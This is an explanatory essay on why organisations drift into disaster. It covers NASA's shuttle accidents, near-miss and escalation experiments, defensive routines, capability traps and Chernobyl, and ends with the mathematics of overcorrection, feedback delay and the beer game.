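She describes some signals as mixed. A flight with little or no damage would follow a flight with erosion, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Other signals were weak because the damage, though beyond what engineers had accepted, occurred in circumstances so unusual that they did not expect a repeat. The gas leak of January 1985, for example, came after an exceptional cold spell in Florida. Finally, signals became routine when erosion occurred so often that it seemed to show the boosters were working as predicted.

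A NASA manager responsible for the boosters later described this last stage in a statement that Sedlar and colleagues quote. He explained that because NASA accepted and expected O-ring erosion, it no longer counted as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight, and there was "no significant difference in risk from previous launches". A nurse who skips an alarm after many false ones has correctly learned that the alarm is unreliable, but every O-ring warning reflected real damage.

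### The teleconference before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch if the O-rings were colder than 12°C, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was about −1°C, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. NASA's booster managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and then recommended launching.

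The engineers' evidence looked weak. They had no adequate tests below 12°C. The worst gas leak had occurred on the coldest flight, but another had occurred at about 24°C. Their charts also concentrated on flights with joint damage. When the Commission later included the flights without damage, the link between cold and damage was much clearer. The type of joint that failed had shown damage on all four launches below 18°C but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

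Contractors normally had to show at a review that the shuttle was safe to fly, but that night the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that several earlier delays had probably made managers more reluctant to postpone again. However, Vaughan argues in her book that managers applied NASA's usual standard for technical arguments, which required numerical evidence, and that the engineers had too little of it. She rejects the popular account that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule.

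The word "deviance" only partly fits NASA's conduct. The agency had departed from its original standard, which allowed no erosion, but through approved procedures. Its staff believed that by following all the rules they had done everything possible to make the mission safe.

### Columbia and the review channels

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle returned to the atmosphere on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions, according to Sedlar and colleagues, and BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that it had struck the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches. Months before the disaster, NASA had downgraded foam loss from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item".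 A few days after the disaster, the shuttle programme manager held up a large piece of foam at a press conference and discounted it as the probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

While *Columbia* was still in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damaged wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report noted that these engineers, like Thiokol's, had to prove that the situation was unsafe. The Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the *Challenger* accident. This conclusion agrees closely with Vaughan's theory but does not independently confirm it, since she worked on the Board's staff and wrote the report's chapter comparing the two disasters.

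Vaughan also found differences between the Challenger and Columbia disasters. NASA first accepted O-ring erosion after the second shuttle flight, but it had accepted damage to the heat-resistant tiles before the shuttle ever flew. The designers expected such damage and budgeted for replacing tiles, so when foam damaged some on the first flight in 1981, NASA classed it as a maintenance problem. Worried engineers wrote memos about the O-rings, but she found no similar paper trail about foam. An organisation that waited for its own engineers to object would therefore have had even less warning of the Columbia disaster than of the Challenger disaster.

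NASA had several channels that could have stopped the flights.

| Channel | Why it did not stop them |
|---|---|
| Flight Readiness Review, a formal and adversarial review at four levels before every launch | Each level depended on the project engineers' own evidence and analysis |
| NASA's internal safety staff | They depended on NASA for money and authority, lost staff to cuts and could not run independent tests |
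| An external safety panel | It was independent but inspected only at infrequent intervals |

These channels could fail without anyone hiding anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and the foam, but those responsible for oversight did not know how serious the problems were. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, meaning that the way an organisation divides work and passes on information conceals how serious a problem is. Problems reached the safety staff only if engineers had already defined them as serious. Adding levels of review made little difference, because every level started from the same analysis and each approval made that analysis look more reliable.

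After *Challenger*, the Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over all safety work. NASA created the office but withheld that authority, and the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA did make other reforms, such as introducing trend analysis and involving engineers throughout the readiness review. But budget cuts later reduced the safety staff again, while NASA had a new schedule to meet for the International Space Station.

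The number of reported anomalies also fell. In a 2013 study summarised by Sedlar and colleagues, Dillon and colleagues found many more reports in early missions than in those shortly before each disaster. They attribute the fall to engineers getting used to anomalies rather than solving them. Engineers did solve some problems, so the count alone cannot show why reports fell, but a manager who relied on it would have thought the programme was getting safer. According to BYU News, NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project, and *Columbia* flew in a period of low reporting.

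### Incubation and the trimming of margins

Before Vaughan's work, the British sociologist Barry Turner argued in a 1976 paper, and then in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), that a disaster has an *incubation period*, during which events that conflict with people's beliefs about danger accumulate unnoticed or misunderstood. One of his cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people. Local people had complained about the heap for years, but officials did not act.

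Turner's remedy would be to collect the scattered evidence and take outsiders more seriously. That would have helped at Aberfan, but NASA already had the O-ring evidence in its files and discussed it before launches. NASA needed someone with the authority and the means to question what the evidence meant.

William Starbuck and Frances Milliken proposed another mechanism in "Challenger: Fine-tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks" (1988). A safety margin looks like waste when nothing goes wrong, so engineers and managers trim it to save money or time. If the next attempt succeeds, they trim it again. This can be sensible for a while, since many margins are larger than necessary, but people may discover how much margin they needed only when something breaks. For example, Vaughan writes that successful missions after *Challenger* revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle, which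 helped to justify cutting NASA's safety staff.

Vaughan describes people becoming more tolerant of the same risk, whereas Starbuck and Milliken describe people increasing the risk itself. Both can happen at once, and past success then becomes a poor predictor of whether the next attempt will succeed.

A short run of successes is weak evidence of safety, even when the risk stays constant. If each flight had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38 per cent chance of completing 24 flights in a row safely. Those 24 safe flights therefore could not rule out a risk that would be intolerable over a hundred flights. NASA also could not learn much about launching in freezing weather from safe launches in warm weather.

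### Experiments on near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people judge near misses and whether learning of one makes them take more risk.

In the first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They gave similar ratings after a success and a near miss, but significantly different ones after a failure. In a 2011 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen explained that the manager had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. The manager's decisions were equally careless in every version. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft could still send data because it happened to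 be facing the right way.

In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked people whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm, with a 40 per cent chance that its wheels would fail. Two groups received the same failure data, but only one also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. According to the 2011 article, about three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13 per cent of the other group.

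Dillon and Tinsley found that people in the near-miss group felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The effect therefore seems to come from how a given risk feels, rather than from learning through experience that the rover was tougher than the data suggested. If an organisation tries to correct complacency by circulating better statistics, people may accept the figures and still take the gamble.

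Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk, whereas those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people took less protective action after hearing of harmless near misses than when they had no information or when the harm in the near miss was obvious. NASA could have treated each damaged O-ring as a seal that had held or as one that had nearly failed, and foam damage allows the same two readings.

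These experiments provide the best evidence that near misses can cause people to take more risk, because the researchers controlled what each group knew. However, the experiments tested individuals' decisions in invented scenarios. A real review board has more time, more data and members who can argue with one another. These differences might weaken the effect, or strengthen it if the members share the same belief.

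### Evidence from other high-risk industries

Many researchers have applied Vaughan's idea outside NASA. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in 2021, excluding papers that discussed only the shuttle disasters, and found 33 papers on high-risk industries that met their criteria: 14 on healthcare, nine on energy and process industries, and ten on other fields. From the 33 papers they built a model of a repeating cycle. Pressure to produce encourages a shortcut, no harm follows, people become less sensitive to the risk, and the shortcut becomes the normal way of working, from which further deviations start.

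The review describes more ordinary cases than the shuttle. Clinicians disconnect monitors before a patient has fully woken from anaesthesia, to get the operating theatre ready sooner. On some railway journeys, drivers routinely pass caution signals the whole way and so become less attentive to them. In most such cases people work around a procedure, whereas NASA approved the change by following its procedure. Enforcing rules more strictly may stop the shortcuts, but it would miss the kind of problem NASA had.

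Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but a declining sense of risk appeared in only three. In energy and process papers, a declining sense of risk appeared in eight of the nine. The difference may reflect what authors in each field choose to write about rather than how people work. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that healthcare's emphasis on individual responsibility and blame could make the problem harder to discuss openly.

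The evidence for the model is limited. Most of the reviewed papers were conceptual articles, case studies or analyses of accident reports, and 21 relied on secondary data. The few studies that collected new data were often small, and one aviation study was based on 28 interviews. Sedlar and colleagues used no formal tool to assess the quality of the papers, a single researcher coded them all, and nobody had tested the resulting model. According to several of the papers, no one has yet measured how much their proposed remedies reduce risk.

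### The hindsight objection

The O-rings and the foam became famous because of the shuttle disasters, but organisations also accept many anomalies that never hurt anyone, and researchers seldom study those. Tinsley and colleagues' 2011 article *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, as quoted in a 2019 blog post of the same name, reports that multiple near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied. If near misses are treated as an alarm, the hit rate in these cases was 100 per cent, but the precision, meaning the share of near misses that are followed by disaster, cannot be known without also studying the harmless ones.

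Suppose an industry accepts 1,000 anomalies in a decade and five of them lead to disasters. An investigator who studied only the disasters would find that each one followed an accepted anomaly. Yet the other 995 decisions did no harm, and a rule against accepting anomalies would have stopped work 200 times for each disaster it prevented. NASA could not have flown the shuttle under such a rule.

Knowing the outcome also makes the warning seem clearer than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event ended think that ending was more likely from the start. Vaughan accepts much of this criticism. She notes that NASA was not indifferent to danger, since it halted flights for problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. She also warns that the *Columbia* accident draws attention away from the mistakes that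 the post-*Challenger* reforms prevented.

She replies in part by reconstructing each decision from what the engineers knew when they made it. This reduces hindsight bias, but the cases still come from disasters. The near-miss experiments avoid both problems, since no disaster had happened and the researchers chose who learned of the near miss. They show that a lucky escape can make people less careful, but they don't measure how often this leads to an accident.

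Reviewers can also judge a decision to accept an anomaly without knowing how it turned out. They can ask whether the engineers understood the cause, whether they set a limit in advance and kept to it, and whether anyone outside the project tested their conclusion. NASA's handling of the O-rings would have failed on the first two counts by mid-1985, even if *Challenger* had landed safely. Researchers could ask the same questions about anomalies that caused no accident, to find out whether badly justified decisions end in accidents more often than well justified ones.

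After *Columbia*, NASA assigned a new engineering and safety centre to review recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle programme. Vaughan doubted whether the centre would have the influence to overturn judgements that NASA had held for years. She also pointed out that researchers know little about organisations that began to accept anomalies as normal and then reversed course.

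## Why organisations persist with decisions they have reason to doubt

After an organisation makes a bad decision, the results that follow give it many chances to reconsider. Researchers in several fields have tried to explain why managers pass up these chances, and the evidence for their explanations varies. Psychologists have studied escalation of commitment in controlled experiments, and the theory of threat rigidity draws partly on laboratory work about stress. Research on defensive routines and the denial of error relies on case studies, as does research on the capability trap, which also uses a mathematical model.

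### Putting more money into a failing choice

*Escalation of commitment* means putting more resources into a course of action because it has gone badly. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling income. Some chose whether the consumer or industrial product line would receive $10 million for development. The others learned that someone else had chosen. All then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two lines.

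In one experiment, students gave the most money to a product line when they had chosen it themselves and it had failed. On average they gave it about $13 million, compared with less than $10 million in each of the other three groups. The product line's prospects were the same whoever had first chosen it. Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984), in *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, report the usual explanation, which is that people invest again to justify their first decision. If the project really is failing, the new money adds to the losses and leaves them with more to justify. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, adds that a larger commitment often does offer a chance of recovering a loss, which makes the cycle tempting. Leeson's growing bets at Barings fit this pattern, although he was also hiding his losses.

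Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Singer and Singer's *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (1986) recreated the condition in which people were responsible for a failure and found no escalation. Some participants split the money about equally, and others reduced the failing division's share. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that escalation could occur without them.

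Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers reported a larger failed replication in Economics and Business Review (2021). They translated Staw's scenario into Polish and analysed answers from 365 people. Participants gave more money to successful products than to failing ones, and whether they had made the first choice had no detectable effect. Only 40 people split the money equally, so most were probably not answering carelessly.

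Staw had asked the responsible students to write a short justification of their first choice. Białek and colleagues left this step out because writing might also improve people's memory of the information, but the omission may have affected their result. If people escalate to justify themselves, writing a defence could help produce the effect. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a 2022 attempt by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. The effect therefore seems to depend on conditions that researchers have not yet identified, and managers responsible for a failure will not necessarily escalate.

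Persisting can also be the right decision. Suppose a company has spent £80 million on a factory and needs another £20 million to finish it. Demand has fallen, so the finished factory will be worth only £50 million. Starting it was a mistake, but finishing it reduces the total loss from £80 million to £50 million. Staw's students had no forecasts like these, and some may have reasonably believed that the failing line needed money to recover. Evidence that a company kept funding a losing project is therefore not enough to show escalation. An investigator also has to ask what return the company could expect from further spending, and whether someone with no stake in the original decision would have approved it.

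Staw and Jerry Ross proposed having a different person make the later decision. Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it, but no support for their proposal to reduce the risk of project failure. A new decision-maker may still be influenced by the old commitment. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which people kept eating a bland cake because someone else had put time and money into baking it.

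### Bad news on its way up

A new decision-maker still needs accurate information. Chris Argyris, an American organisational theorist, argued that organisations are particularly bad at passing on information that calls their decisions into question. He illustrated the problem with a thermostat, which turns on the heat when a room gets too cold. He called this *single-loop learning* because it corrects an error without questioning the goal. *Double-loop learning* would also involve asking whether the set temperature was right. For a company, fixing faults in a product is single-loop learning, while asking whether it should make the product at all is double-loop learning.

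In "Double Loop Learning in Organizations" (1977), Argyris described a corporation that lost more than $100 million on a product he called X. At least five people, three plant managers and two marketing officials, knew it was a failure six years before the company stopped making it. At first they hoped that hard work would save it. When they gave up hope, they spent a long time writing memos that would tell the truth without shocking top managers, who were publicly enthusiastic about the product.

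Middle managers found the memos too blunt. Their own studies had supported the decision to make Product X, so they wanted time to check the gloomy predictions and find something positive to propose. They eventually passed on the bad news a little at a time, and they shortened the memos, explaining that top managers disliked long ones. Top managers learned there was a problem, but not how serious it was or how little control anyone had over it.

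Nobody in this chain had to lie for important information to be lost. Checking a claim, proposing a solution and keeping a memo short are all sensible habits, but together they removed it. Argyris called such habits *defensive routines* when they protect people from embarrassment or threat and so prevent them from discovering its causes. Both links in the loop are negative. A larger error is more embarrassing to report, so less information reaches the top, and managers with less information leave more of the error uncorrected. Asking for more reports is a single-loop remedy and may fail, because the new reports pass through the same people.

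People also avoid discussing the routines themselves. A manager might tell staff to take risks but never to make mistakes. Staff see the contradiction, but everyone acts as if it did not exist. To counter this, Argyris had managers practise discussing such things. In one exercise, they wrote a difficult conversation on one side of a page and what they had thought but not said on the other. They then examined the page with colleagues and practised explaining their reasoning and inviting others to test it.

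The evidence comes mainly from Argyris's cases and from recorded conversations in companies he advised. They show clearly how a message changes as it moves up an organisation, but Argyris often judged the effects of training he had run himself. Hindsight may also distort the Product X story, since some gloomy memos are wrong and middle managers are right to delay those.

### How repairs crowd out prevention

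Managers can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate information. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described how this happens in "Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement" (2002). A team that misses its targets can work harder or improve its process. Working harder raises output at once, while improving the process takes time away from production and raises output only later, so a team under pressure tends to skip maintenance, training and the search for the causes of defects. The process gradually deteriorates, output falls and the pressure returns. Repenning and Sterman call this a *capability trap*.

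A hypothetical team spends 60 of its 100 weekly working hours on production, 20 on repairs and 20 on prevention. Every week, wear adds four hours to the weekly repair load, and each hour of prevention takes 0.2 hours off it, so 20 hours of prevention exactly offset the wear. The manager then demands 65 hours of production a week for four weeks. Repairs cannot wait, so the extra five hours come out of prevention.

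| Week | Production (hours) | Repairs (hours) | Prevention (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 65 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 65 | 24 | 11 |
| 5 (push ends) | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| 8 | 60 | 29 | 11 |
| 12 | 60 | 39 | 1 |
| 13 | 57 | 43 | 0 |

The manager drops the higher target after the fourth week, but the decline continues. Repairs now leave only 15 hours for prevention, and the team needs 20 to stop the repair load from growing. By week 13 there is no time for prevention, and production has fallen below its original level. The higher target gained 20 hours of production, but to undo the damage starting in week 5, the manager would have to cut production to 50 hours a week for five weeks, losing 50 hours.

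The manager is likely to misread these figures. Production rose as soon as he demanded more, which suggests that the team had been holding back. When production falls two months later, he will probably conclude that the team has become lazy again and demand another push. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error. Workers under this pressure may also hide the shortcuts they take, which makes the real cause harder to see.

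Less prevention leads to more repairs, which leave even less time for prevention, so the loop amplifies the original shortfall. If the team instead spends more than 20 hours on prevention, repairs shrink and free still more time for it. Repenning and Sterman recommend protecting time for improvement and accepting that output will fall before it rises. They also want managers to look for faults in the process before blaming the workers. The title of their 2001 article, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened", suggests that this takes patience.

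The evidence comes from two improvement programmes at one company. The manufacturing programme succeeded, while the product development programme largely failed. Manufacturing improvements show results sooner, which fits the theory that the delay makes the trap hard to escape, but the programmes also differed in other ways. The model shows that these assumptions are enough to produce a trap, but not how many workplaces meet them. In the example above, a team would avoid the decline if it could hire help for a month or if its equipment wore out slowly enough.

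### Narrowing under threat

Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in "Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior" (1981) that an organisation often becomes less open to new ideas once its losses are obvious. Under threat, people pay attention to fewer sources of information and rely more on what they already believe, and control moves to a few people at the top. Both changes make the organisation more likely to fall back on its most familiar response. This can help if the threat is also familiar. In a fire, for example, a practised drill and a clear chain of command are useful. But if conditions have changed, the old response fails, the threat grows and the organisation becomes even more rigid.

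One example is the Swedish company Facit, described in *Organizations as Action Generators* (Starbuck, 1983). By 1970 it employed 14,000 people, and no other company could make mechanical calculators of the same quality at so low a cost. Its top managers considered its typewriters, desks and computers peripheral. Some engineers and lower-level managers knew that electronic calculators were coming, but this knowledge did not reach the top managers. The company collected information from its own customers, who liked mechanical calculators, and none from people who were buying electronic ones.

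Demand for mechanical calculators then collapsed. During two years of losses, top managers closed typewriter and furniture factories to save the calculator factories. After a larger firm bought Facit, its new managers found that demand for typewriters was at least three times what the company could make, and demand for office furniture at least twice. Sales staff had been turning orders away. One of Facit's subsidiaries had already designed electronic calculators. The company recovered in less than a year.

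Threat rigidity predicts that a company in crisis will protect its old product, as Facit did, but Starbuck explains Facit's behaviour differently. In his account, routines had narrowed the company's attention while it was still growing and profitable, so the threat cannot be the original cause. The threat may explain why its attention stayed narrow through two years of losses.

The support for threat rigidity comes partly from laboratory studies of individuals under stress, which Staw, Sandelands and Dutton reviewed along with studies of groups and of organisations in crisis. The laboratory evidence is stronger for individuals than for organisations, and how individuals react to stress does not fully explain how a company behaves. Threat rigidity also seems to conflict with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and which holds that people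 facing losses tend to take more risk. The two theories are compatible if managers gamble on a familiar strategy, as Facit's did when they sacrificed profitable products for calculators.

The 1981 paper implies a remedy, though it was mainly an explanation rather than a guide for managers. An organisation in trouble could deliberately consult more people than usual, particularly those outside the main business, and leave some decisions to lower levels. Facit had two years in which to do this, though an emergency that lasts minutes would leave no time for it.

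### Denial of error and the case of Chernobyl

Facit's managers seem to have sincerely misunderstood their situation. In *The Architecture of Self-deceit*, Arellano-Gault (2026) instead examines people who have evidence of an error and work to avoid recognising it. He separates Class 1 errors, which come from bounded rationality (limited time, information and ability to calculate), from Class 2 errors, which are the stratagems people use to avoid admitting a Class 1 error. He argues that loyalty, hierarchy and quick agreement help a group act but can also silence the people who would point out its mistakes.

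Arellano-Gault illustrates this distinction mainly with the Soviet response to the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Ukraine on 26 April 1986. Drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy, he describes early reports to Moscow that played down the disaster and a plant director who claimed to have the situation under control. Officials did not warn the people of Pripyat, less than three kilometres away, and did not evacuate them for more than 36 hours. He then describes how denial became routine. Officials withheld data on the number of people affected, and Soviet institutions pushed aside scientists who disagreed. New staff inherited these practices, so the denial no longer depended on the people who had begun it.

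The historical record supports the account of delay and secrecy at Chernobyl. Soviet television first announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. But not all of the delay came from officials denying the danger. The first radioactive plume largely missed Pripyat, and readings in the town rose sharply only during the following night. A government commission arrived from Moscow on the evening of 26 April and decided within hours to evacuate the town.

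Arellano-Gault also quotes Plokhy as saying that doctors could diagnose radiation sickness only if officials had confirmed the patient's exposure, which almost never happened. This cannot apply to the plant staff and firefighters. According to the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation, doctors confirmed acute radiation sickness in 134 of them, and 28 died of it in 1986.

In some ways, the causes of the Chernobyl explosion fit the theory of denial better than its aftermath does. In August 1986, Soviet officials told foreign experts that the operators were mostly to blame. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency largely accepted this at first, but its 1992 report, *INSAG-7*, gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Under some conditions, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly raise its power instead. Specialists had observed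 this effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it by 1986.

This makes the two classes of error harder to separate. Arellano-Gault treats the explosion as a technical failure that officials then denied, but people had known about a dangerous flaw for years before the explosion and left it in place. An outsider can't easily tell whether they were denying the flaw or were merely slow to act. The whole theory has this difficulty, because investigators have to infer what people were avoiding. Arellano-Gault acknowledges that calling something a trap is a judgement that not everyone involved will share.

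He recommends that decision-makers be prudent and assume from the start that they will make mistakes, that some will be hard to see, and that their own group may be hiding them. He concedes that this advice is difficult to follow, because the habits that produce denial are often the ones that allow people to act.

### Corrections that undermine one another

Some failures occur without denial or fear, because decisions undermine one another's rationality. The American political scientist Paul Schulman called this process *decisional tunnelling* in "The 'Logic' of Organizational Irrationality" (1989). For example, a factory might stop storing spare parts because its machines are well maintained, and cut maintenance because it can always replace a broken part. Either decision makes sense on its own, but each removes the reason for the other. Schulman's argument is conceptual, so it can help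 identify such decisions but not estimate how common they are.

Gotsi et al. studied a corporate laboratory where corrections interfered with each other over a long period. A large American technology company, which they call Tech, founded the laboratory in 1970 to invent radically new and profitable products. For the first 17 years, the researchers concentrated on invention. Competitors and firms in other industries turned most of the laboratory's inventions into products. Product managers complained, but Tech's leaders imposed few deadlines or penalties, so the researchers had little reason to change.

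In 1988 Tech set specific business targets, cut budgets and closed projects that did not promise a product. The laboratory overcompensated. Teams that had once explored an idea for ten years now built a first prototype within six months, and one team leader complained that there was no longer time to reflect. From 1992 Tech tried to revive exploration by giving the laboratory research themes, but it kept the business targets and praised the laboratory for meeting them. The praise weakened the new policy, because researchers remembered the budget cuts and stayed with short-term work. In 2002 Tech turned the laboratory into an independent company.

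Each correction addressed the most visible symptom, and the researchers' response to one correction shaped their response to the next. Gotsi et al. argue that Tech's leaders never dealt with the underlying problem, that the two goals were almost impossible to meet together. They advise senior managers to find out why staff resist a goal before changing the targets again, and to work with middle managers who can turn competing demands into daily tasks.

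The study covers one laboratory, and 241 of the 311 documents from its main archive came from the laboratory rather than from Tech. Tech's leaders might have disputed the description of a vicious circle, since they had wanted faster delivery in 1988 and got it. By 1996, one presentation to them reported that every project had moved to the product divisions within a year.

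## How correcting too much or too late makes results worse

The corporate laboratory overcompensated when its parent company asked for products. Any balancing loop can overcompensate if each correction is too large or comes too late. A little algebra shows how large and how late is too much.

### Deming's funnel

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming taught managers about overcorrection with an experiment he credited to Lloyd Nelson, a statistician at an American manufacturer. Someone repeatedly drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to make it come to rest on a target. Where the marble stops varies a little even when the funnel stays still.

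Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes Deming's four rules for aiming a funnel that drops marbles at a target. The first is to point the funnel at the target and leave it alone. Under the second, the operator corrects every miss, so if the marble stops 3 cm to the right, he moves the funnel 3 cm to the left. This doubles the variance of the results (the average squared distance from their mean). The other two rules do even more harm, because the marbles land further and further from the target. One measures the same correction from the target instead of from the funnel's current position, and the other puts the funnel wherever the last marble stopped.

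To see why the second rule fails, let m be the setting error, meaning how far off target the funnel points. Each result is m + e, where e is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of s². After each result, the operator changes the setting by −k times that result. Here k is the *gain*, the size of the correction for a given observed deviation, and it equals 1 under Deming's second rule. The next setting error is

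m − k(m + e) = (1 − k)m − ke.

After many drops, the variance of the setting error settles at some value V. The noise in the latest drop is independent of the setting, so their variances add:

V = (1 − k)²V + k²s², which gives V = ks²/(2 − k).

The variance of the results is V + s², or 2s²/(2 − k), compared with s² if no adjustments are made. Correcting all of each miss (k = 1) doubles the variance to 2s², which makes a typical miss 41 per cent larger. Correcting half of each miss raises the variance by a third. As k approaches 2, the variance grows without limit, because each correction overshoots by almost as much as the error it was meant to remove.

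The funnel was pointing at the target from the start, so the operator had nothing to correct. Each adjustment reversed the chance error from one drop and added it to the next. Deming called this tampering. The Deming Institute says the experiment represents management habits such as adjusting a process whenever a result falls outside requirements.

The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes a demonstration in which volunteers fired a catapult at a target. Their results varied most when they adjusted their aim to hit it, and significantly less when they kept the catapult still and launched it the same way every time.

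### When correction helps

The funnel experiment assumes that nothing changes except by chance. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, Macgregor (1990) objected that such conditions are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control had produced excellent results for decades. In a chemical plant, for example, raw materials vary and equipment gets dirty, so a setting that was right last week may be wrong today.

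We can add this to the model by letting the setting drift by a random step of variance q after each result. The variance of the results then becomes

s² + (k²s² + q)/(k(2 − k)).

The table compares a stable process with one in which q is a quarter of s².

| Gain (k) | Variance with no drift | Variance with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00s² | Grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 1.05s² | 2.37s² |
| 0.39 | 1.24s² | 1.64s² |
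| 1 | 2.00s² | 2.25s² |
| 1.5 | 4.00s² | 4.33s² |

When a process drifts, leaving it alone is the worst policy in the long run. Correcting each deviation in full is much better, and correcting about 39 per cent of each deviation is better still. Partial correction spreads the response over several results, so chance errors partly cancel out while a lasting change still gets corrected.

The best gain is (√(r² + 4r) − r)/2, where r = q/s² is the ratio of drift variance to noise variance. It is zero for a stable process, 0.62 when the two variances are equal, and 0.83 when the drift variance is four times the noise variance. Deming and Macgregor were therefore both right about the processes they had in mind. However, managers seldom know r, and they cannot tell from a single bad result whether drift or noise caused it.

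### How delay makes a loop unstable

Delay can make a correction harmful even without noise. Suppose a shower turns 5°C too cold, and every few seconds the bather adjusts the tap enough to remove 80 per cent of the error he feels. If the water responds at once, the error falls to 1°C and then to 0.2°C. If the water takes time to reach him, he keeps turning the tap after he has already corrected the error.

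In the model, a correction that uses a reading d steps old changes the setting error from m(t) to m(t) − k·m(t − d). The error dies away only if

k < 2 sin(π/(2(2d + 1))),

with the angle in radians. This limit is the gain at which the error swings back and forth forever without growing or shrinking.

| Delay (d) | Largest stable gain | The shower at a gain of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 2 | 5° too cold, then 1°, then 0.2° |
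| 1 step | 1 | Swings from 5° too cold to 3.8° too hot, 2.8° too cold and 1.9° too hot |
| 2 steps | 0.62 | Swings from 5° too cold to 7.8° too hot, 10.8° too cold and 16° too hot |

The bather follows the same rule in every row, and only the delay changes. A board that corrects 80 per cent of each shortfall every month, using figures two months old, would produce the growing swings shown in the last row.

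Delay increases variance even when the feedback loop stays stable. In the drifting process above, a gain of 0.39 gave a variance of 1.64s². If each reading is one step old, the same gain gives 1.98s², and the best gain falls to about 0.29. An organisation that gets its information late should therefore make smaller corrections, though the pressure to act usually grows the longer a problem lasts.

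### The beer game

Managers know what they have already ordered, so in principle they could allow for the delay. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper, used the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise, to test whether people do this. *Management Science* published the study in 1989.

Four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. Beer arrives about three weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but cannot deliver costs $1.00. Players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers order four cases a week, then eight from week 5 until the end.

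Sterman collected records of 48 games and discarded those with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. A small rise in customer orders turned into a large swing that grew at almost every stage of the supply chain.

| Average of 11 games | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
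| Variance of weekly orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |

Players ran out of beer and ordered more, then ended up with far too much when it all arrived. Researchers call this growth in orders along a supply chain the bullwhip effect.

The teams' costs averaged $2,028. The best possible play was too complex to calculate, so Sterman compared their costs with those of a simple ordering rule, which cost $204 with its best settings, though perfect play might have cost even less. The rule used only information that the players had, but Sterman chose its settings by simulating this same pattern of demand, which gave it an advantage. The discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings and higher costs, so the 11 he kept probably make the players look a little better than they were.

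The same rule, fitted to each player, explained about 71 per cent of the variation in their orders on average:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order).

In this rule, α is the gain and β is the share of outstanding orders the player takes into account. The average β was only 0.34, and five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of their outstanding orders. Sterman compares ignoring these orders to ordering another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived.

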